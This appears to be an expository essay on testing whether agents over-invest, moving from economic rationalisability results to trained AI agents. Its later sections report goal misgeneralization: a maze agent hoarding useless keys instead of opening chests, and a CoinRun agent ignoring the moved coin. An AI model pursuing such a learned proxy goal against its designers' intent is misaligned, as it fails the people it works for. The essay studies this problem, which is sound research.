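| | Don't invest | Invest, then withdraw | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad state | 0 | −1 | −2 |

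Suppose the executive invests once and then withdraws. A critic might call this incompetent, because it loses 1 in both states and doing nothing would have lost 0. In hindsight, the investment was excessive in either state.

But it may have been the best choice at the time. Let $p$ be the executive's credence in the good state, and suppose the executive expects to learn the state after the first round. The executive will then invest again in the good state and withdraw in the bad one, so the first investment is worth

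$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1.$$

The expected gain is positive whenever $p$ is greater than 1/3. With even odds, an executive who pays 1 for the chance to continue, and plans to withdraw after bad news, expects to gain 0.5 overall.

The defence depends on the executive expecting news. An executive who expected to learn nothing between the two rounds could not have planned to invest and then withdraw. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether any news was due, but the analyst in the model can't, so has to allow for the possibility.

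### Advice that can't use the future

To show that a sequence is not rationalisable, the analyst needs an objection that holds whatever the agent knew. De Oliveira and Lamba express such objections as deviation rules. A deviation rule assigns a replacement, possibly chosen at random, to every sequence of actions the agent might otherwise take.

The advice for any period can depend only on what the agent would have done up to and including that period. The critic's advice to the executive is "don't invest if you are going to withdraw", but the executive doesn't yet know whether they will withdraw. The nearest usable advice is "don't invest". This also rules out investing when the executive would have invested twice, and in the good state following it then leaves them 2 worse off.

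Let $D(a)$ be the replacement for sequence $a$, and let $u(a,s)$ be the utility of sequence $a$ in state $s$, averaged over any random choices. The rule truly dominates $a$ if

$$u(D(a),s) > u(a,s) \quad\text{for every state } s,$$

and

$$u(D(b),s) \ge u(b,s) \quad\text{for every sequence } b \text{ and every state } s.$$

A deviation rule advises the agent how to change its actions. It truly dominates a sequence of actions if it improves on that sequence in every state and never does harm if the agent would have done something else. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that a sequence of actions is not rationalisable if and only if some deviation rule truly dominates it.

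One half of the proof is easy. If such a rule exists, an agent that sometimes takes $a$ could follow the rule instead. It would do better whenever it would have taken $a$ and no worse otherwise, so its original strategy wasn't the best available.

The other half is more surprising. If $a$ is not rationalisable, a single piece of advice would help the agent under every prior and flow of information that leads to $a$, even though the advice that helps could have differed from case to case. De Oliveira and Lamba first show that we can treat any flow of information as a series of recommended actions that the agent has reason to follow. They then use a duality argument to show that one piece of advice works in every case. The analyst can therefore search for that advice by linear programming instead of examining every possible flow of information. An earlier version, de Oliveira and Lamba (2019),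 adds that a single piece of advice can expose all the sequences that are not rationalisable in a given problem.

### Waiting too long for information

In their second example, a firm can adopt technology X or technology Y. It earns 5 if it picks the one that suits the state and 3 if it picks the other. It can also choose later, but delay multiplies its payoff by $\delta < 1$.

If $\delta$ is 0.7 and the firm waits, it can earn at most 3.5. The firm may not yet know what it would adopt later, so it can't always follow advice to adopt that option at once. Adopting X at once doesn't always help either, since a firm that would have waited and correctly chosen Y would get 3 instead of 3.5.

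Tossing a coin to choose between the two technologies gives an expected payoff of 4 in either state, so it beats waiting whatever the firm would have learned. The firm doesn't need to toss the coin. Since the two technologies' payoffs average 4, at least one technology must have an expected payoff of 4 or more by the firm's own credences, and a maximiser can adopt that one.

Waiting therefore isn't rationalisable if $5\delta < 4$, that is, if $\delta < 4/5$. If $\delta$ is 4/5 or more, a firm that began with even credences and expected to learn the state could reasonably wait. The expected value of perfect information gives the same threshold. It is 5 − 4 = 1 with even credences, and no other credences make it larger. Waiting reduces a fully informed firm's payoff by $5(1-\delta)$, which is more than 1 when $\delta < 4/5$, so a firm that waits in that case loses more from the delay than any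 information about the state could be worth to it.

### A limit on the factory

The same method can limit how much the agent in charge of the factory could reasonably build. If we know that the agent wants only output and expects the factory to close after 11 periods, building for eight periods is not rationalisable. Building for five periods instead of eight, and then producing, raises output from 27 to 36, and no other plan does better.

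If the agent may expect any closing date from 11 to 17 periods, building for eight periods becomes rationalisable, because it is the best plan for a factory that runs for 17. Building for ten periods is still not rationalisable. The advice "build at most eight times, and produce instead of building again" raises that plan's output from 11 to 27 units if the factory closes after 11 periods, and from 77 to 81 if it closes after 17. The advice never lowers the output of any other plan, because after eight periods of building, producing for a period makes 9 units, whereas building for another period would add one unit in each of at most eight later periods.

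An agent that wants only output and builds for ten periods must therefore either think the factory might run for more than 17 periods or be over-investing by its own standard. If we allow every possible closing date, this limit disappears. Zambrano's result is that any behaviour fits some set of payoffs and beliefs, so the test needs both a known utility function and a list of possible states.

De Oliveira and Lamba also assume that what the agent learns doesn't depend on what it does. This assumption is restrictive for investments such as research, where the agent has to invest to learn. They report that Makris and Renou (2023) have extended true dominance to cover such cases.

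### What a population can reveal

A single executive who invests and then withdraws gives the analyst no grounds for complaint, but the results of a thousand executives might. Suppose a thousand firms face the executive's problem with the same utility function and prior, and receive their information independently. Suppose also that 700 invest and withdraw while 300 invest twice. If none had invested, the first group would have avoided losses of 700 in total, and the others would have given up gains of at most 600. Whatever the states were, the firms would have been better off on average without the project.

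De Oliveira and Lamba show that at most two-thirds of firms can rationally invest and then withdraw. This limit is reached when the good state has a probability of 1/3 and every firm learns the truth after the first round. Investing is then worth exactly zero, so a maximiser may do it, and two-thirds of the firms later withdraw.

The test is stricter if the analyst also sees how the projects turn out. Suppose that, of 1,000 firms, 600 withdraw and 400 invest twice, and that half of the 400 are in the good state and half in the bad one. The gains and losses of the 400 cancel out, so the 1,000 firms lose 600 in total. Although fewer than two-thirds withdrew, these results show that the firms would have done better not to invest.

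It matters whether the firms' information is independent. If all the firms relied on one optimistic forecast and the forecaster then withdrew it, they could all rationally invest and then pull out. An analyst who ignored this might count one shared disappointment as a thousand separate mistakes.

Similar reasoning applies to waiting. With $\delta$ at 0.9, a single firm can reasonably wait, but firms that wait should sometimes learn something that changes their choice. The largest share that can rationally wait and then adopt X is

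$$3 - \frac{2}{\delta},$$

or about 78 per cent. If a thousand firms waited and 900 of them then adopted X, they should have adopted X at once. The 900 would each have gained at least 0.3 and the other 100 would each have lost at most 1.5, for a total gain of at least 120.

### Learning the agent's utility instead

If the analyst assumes that the firm is rational, they can also infer a lower bound on $\delta$ from its behaviour. If the firm waits, $\delta$ is at least 0.8. If 90 per cent of a large population of independent firms wait and then adopt X, $\delta$ must be at least 0.95.

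But we can't use the same observation both to estimate $\delta$ and to test whether the firm is rational. If we estimate the cost of delay by assuming that no firm waits too long, we will find that none does. We first need other evidence about the cost of delay.

De Oliveira and Lamba prove that any sequence of actions rationalisable for one agent is also rationalisable for a more risk-averse one. In the example with two technologies, the limit of 4/5 assumes that the firm's utility is the amount it earns. If its utility is instead the logarithm of that amount, an even gamble between 5 and 3 is worth the same to it as a certain $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87. The firm can then reasonably wait with $\delta$ as low as 0.775.

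An observer who underestimates an agent's risk aversion may therefore mistake reasonable caution for over-investment. An observer who allows for any degree of risk aversion will object to fewer choices, but still to some. Waiting is never rationalisable here if $\delta$ is below 3/5, because either technology earns at least 3 immediately and waiting earns less than 3 at best.

### Testing purchases without knowing the utility function

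An observer can sometimes test for maximisation while knowing much less about the agent's utility. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2014) considers people who buy payouts that they receive only in particular states. The observer sees the prices and purchases, but not the buyer's credences or exact utility function. The test assumes that the buyer's credences stay the same, that more money is always better, that the buyer isn't risk-seeking, and that a given amount of money is worth the same in every state.

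Suppose a farmer buys payments for a wet year and a dry year. We can put one of their examples in these terms.

| | Price of 1 in a wet year | Price of 1 in a dry year | Bought for a wet year | Bought for a dry year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second purchase | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first purchase, the farmer buys more for a wet year than for a dry one, although buying for a wet year costs one and a half times as much. This makes sense only if the farmer thinks a wet year is at least one and a half times as likely as a dry one. In the second purchase, the prices are equal and the farmer buys more for a dry year, which makes sense only if the farmer thinks a dry year is at least as likely as a wet one. So no single set of credences fits both purchases.

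With two states and two purchases, the complete test consists of two conditions, and the farmer breaks the first of them. If someone buys more for a wet year than for a dry one in one purchase, and the reverse in another, the relative price of wet-year money must be no higher in the first purchase than in the second. In symbols, with a prime for the second purchase,

$$\frac{p_{\text{wet}}}{p_{\text{dry}}} \le \frac{p'_{\text{wet}}}{p'_{\text{dry}}}.$$

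The other condition is that if someone buys more wet-year money than before, and less dry-year money, the price of wet-year money relative to dry-year money must not have risen.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the farmer is irrational. If floods damage the farmer's house, money may matter more in a wet year. Echenique and Saito show that state-dependent utilities can explain both purchases. In another of their examples, a buyer fails the test but could be maximising a utility function that rises twice as fast between 9 and 10 as elsewhere. Someone who urgently needed exactly 10 to pay a debt might value money roughly this way.

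They also point out that every purchase would be rationalisable if the buyer's prior could change each time. Knowing the probabilities makes the test stricter. If we knew that wet and dry years were equally likely and that the farmer knew this, the first purchase would be enough to fail the test.

A failed test also doesn't show which purchase was wrong. The farmer may have bought too much cover for a wet year the first time or too little the second time. We would need the farmer's credences to say which, so it is easier to reject maximisation than to find over-investment.

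### Keys and chests

A firm's owners can say they want profit, and economists have some idea of what people want from money. Over-investment is harder to judge in a machine that learned its goal in training, because even its designer may not know the goal.

The agent that collected keys and ignored chests comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They adapted a video game in which the agent moves through a maze and picks up keys. When an agent with a key reaches a chest, the chest opens and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

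During training, each maze had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting as many keys as possible helped the agent open more chests. The researchers then tested the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

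The agent over-invested in keys by the designer's goal. We can't tell whether it over-invested by its own utility until we know what that utility is. If it wanted to open chests, it planned poorly, because it gathered far more keys than it could use. If it valued keys for their own sake, it planned quite well, and the keys weren't an investment at all.

The size of the loss doesn't settle whether the agent is seeking chests or keys. In training, each step of delay multiplied the value of a reward by 0.999, so a 50-step detour reduces the value of a chest by only about 5 per cent. An agent that sought chests but planned slightly badly might easily make such a detour. Abandoning the remaining chests to chase a picture of keys is a much bigger loss, but it is also an odd way to seek keys, since the agent can't pick up the ones in the picture.

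### Which observations would decide?

Some mazes are much more useful than others for telling which goal an agent has. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the environment and compares the goal of opening chests with a goal that rewards keys as well. The two goals lead to similar behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but to different behaviour in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, because an agent that values keys will usually make long detours to collect the surplus keys first.

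We could design sharper tests. The table compares an agent that seeks chests but sometimes plans badly with an agent that cares only about collecting keys.

| Maze | Seeker of chests | Seeker of keys |
|---|---|---|
| Keys but no chests | Has no reason to collect anything | Collects the keys |
| Chests only, and the agent starts with enough keys | Opens the chests | Has no reason to open them |
| A useless key far away and a chest nearby, when the agent already has a key | Usually opens the chest first | Goes for the key |

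If the agent collected keys in the first maze and opened chests in the second, it might value both. The third maze would then help measure how much it valued each. We could move the useless key further away and see how long a detour the agent would make for it.

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind on another agent, which they had trained on the game CoinRun. The only reward was a coin that always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Its goal might have been to reach the wall or simply to move right, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

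The agent in the same test had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward to expect from each position. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept going. An observer who worked out the agent's utility from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Judging such an agent by its own utility requires deciding which part to use, and there may be no single utility function that fits both.

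### When a mistake looks like a goal

Langosco and colleagues also use a statistical method for deciding whether a machine is pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of the machine's path $\tau$. One is that the machine is an "agent" pursuing some goal $R$ on a list, with occasional random errors. The other is that it is a "device" that follows fixed responses to whatever is in front of it. The probability of the path if the machine is an agent is

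$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of goal $R$. A similar sum over possible devices gives the probability of the path if the machine is a device.

They tried this on paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths by simple rules rather than taking them from trained machines. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

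The same approach could help to distinguish goals. Suppose a clumsy chest-seeker passes over a chest to fetch a useless key 20 per cent of the time, and a key-seeker does so 90 per cent of the time. Each such choice multiplies the odds that the agent seeks keys by 4.5. Even if the odds started at 100 to 1 in favour of chests, five such choices in a row would bring them to about 18 to 1 in favour of keys.

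This calculation depends on how we model mistakes. If the chest-seeking agent has a habit that always sends it to the nearest key, both explanations predict the same choices, and observing more of them won't help us tell the explanations apart. We would have to look for situations where a habit and a desire would produce different behaviour. For example, if we blocked the usual route, an agent that wanted keys would find another, while an agent with a simple habit might get stuck against a wall.

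More training wouldn't settle the question either, because it can change what an agent pursues as well as improve its planning. In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more reliably when researchers moved it in just 2 per cent of the training levels, but the behaviour of those agents doesn't show what the original ones were pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inferring a reward function from behaviour, which Amin and Singh (2016) studied. Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes neither the best plans nor any verdict about over-investment by the agent's own standard. Other differences affect behaviour only in situations we haven't yet observed, such as mazes with surplus keys, so new experiments can reveal them.

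According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to those environments. The paper considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

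If we infer the agent's utility by assuming that it never makes mistakes, we have already assumed that it never over-invests by the standard of that utility. A fairer test would be to estimate the agent's goal in some mazes, write down what that goal implies for surplus keys, and only then observe the agent in mazes that have them.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal they have chosen for it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a model achieves on a task with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means it used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that measures blocks poorly may fail to build the tallest tower but can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

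This separates lack of ability from lack of effort, which an observer of over-investment often needs to do. Suppose we apply such a measure to the 11-period factory, for an agent that can find the best plan. Choosing at random in every period would make 19.25 units on average, and the maximum is 36. On a linear scale from 0 for the random average to 1 for the maximum, an agent that builds for eight periods and makes 27 units scores about 0.46. An agent that alternates between building and producing makes 20 units and scores only 0.04.

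A score of 0.46 measures how far the agent served the designer's goal, but we can't tell from it why the agent fell short. The agent could have miscalculated, or it could have had a different goal that included a bonus for building, and pursued that goal perfectly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* describes another approach, which tests how well a proposed utility function predicts the agent's behaviour. It also points to the limits of relying on behaviour, and looks inside the model for representations related to the goal, which could supply independent evidence. If a maze agent's internal activity tracked the nearest key when no chest was present, that would support the view that it sought keys. But the critic in CoinRun shows that a value recorded inside an agent does not necessarily guide its actions.

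*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because both behavioural and internal approaches rest on assumptions about what counts as a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) says that the standard theory treats an agent's decisions as uncaused, although real agents are part of their environment, which can influence them.

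These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but they don't make every description of an agent equally good. The observer chooses which goals to consider, but "it seeks keys" and "it seeks chests" still lead to different predictions about a maze with only keys.

### Do capable agents become maximisers?

If capable agents tended to become expected-utility maximisers, we would have less need to test them one by one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives two reasons to expect that they do. One is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, it behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The other is that competition may select for agents that we can model well as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way.

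Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an artificial intelligence should care that a formalism is popular among academics. The usual answer is that an agent that isn't a maximiser could suffer sure losses, like the person who kept paying a penny to swap fruit. Tarsney doubts that optimisation would weed out such agents, and cites criticisms by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

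Thornley's criticism concerns completeness, one of the four conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a factory agent cares about output and noise but has no rate for trading one against the other. It prefers a noisy plan that makes 36 units to a noisy plan that makes 35, but it has no view on how either compares with a quiet plan that makes 20. It might swap the 36-unit plan for the quiet one, and then swap the quiet one for the 35-unit plan, which would lose it a unit of output without reducing the noise.

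*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports Thornley's reply to such arguments, which is that the agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the 36-unit plan, it would refuse the 35-unit one. The paper also says that Petersen (2023) has turned this idea into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such losses.

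The reply matters for over-investment because it shows that an agent can refuse every plan it thinks worse than a smaller available one without having a utility function. The agent in the noisy factory would still reject eight periods of building in favour of five if both were equally noisy. But it couldn't say whether five noisy periods were too many compared with two quiet ones.

Bales attacks the argument more broadly. In a summary of Bales's paper, Harris divides the argument into three claims: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what maximisers will do. Bales rejects all three. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, he argues that behaving like a maximiser can have significant drawbacks and only limited benefits.

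Calculation takes effort, and *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. A 101-period factory has about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ possible sequences of building and producing. An agent can find the best plan for such a simple factory without listing them all, but most real problems lack the structure that makes this possible. An agent that uses a rule of thumb will sometimes build too much, but it may still do better overall than one that tries to maximise exactly, because it saves effort.

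Competition could still remove the more harmful mistakes, but how far it does so depends on which mistakes agents have a chance to make during selection. The agent that collected keys had been trained extensively and rewarded only for opening chests. But every training maze had fewer keys than chests, so collecting all the keys had never lowered its reward.
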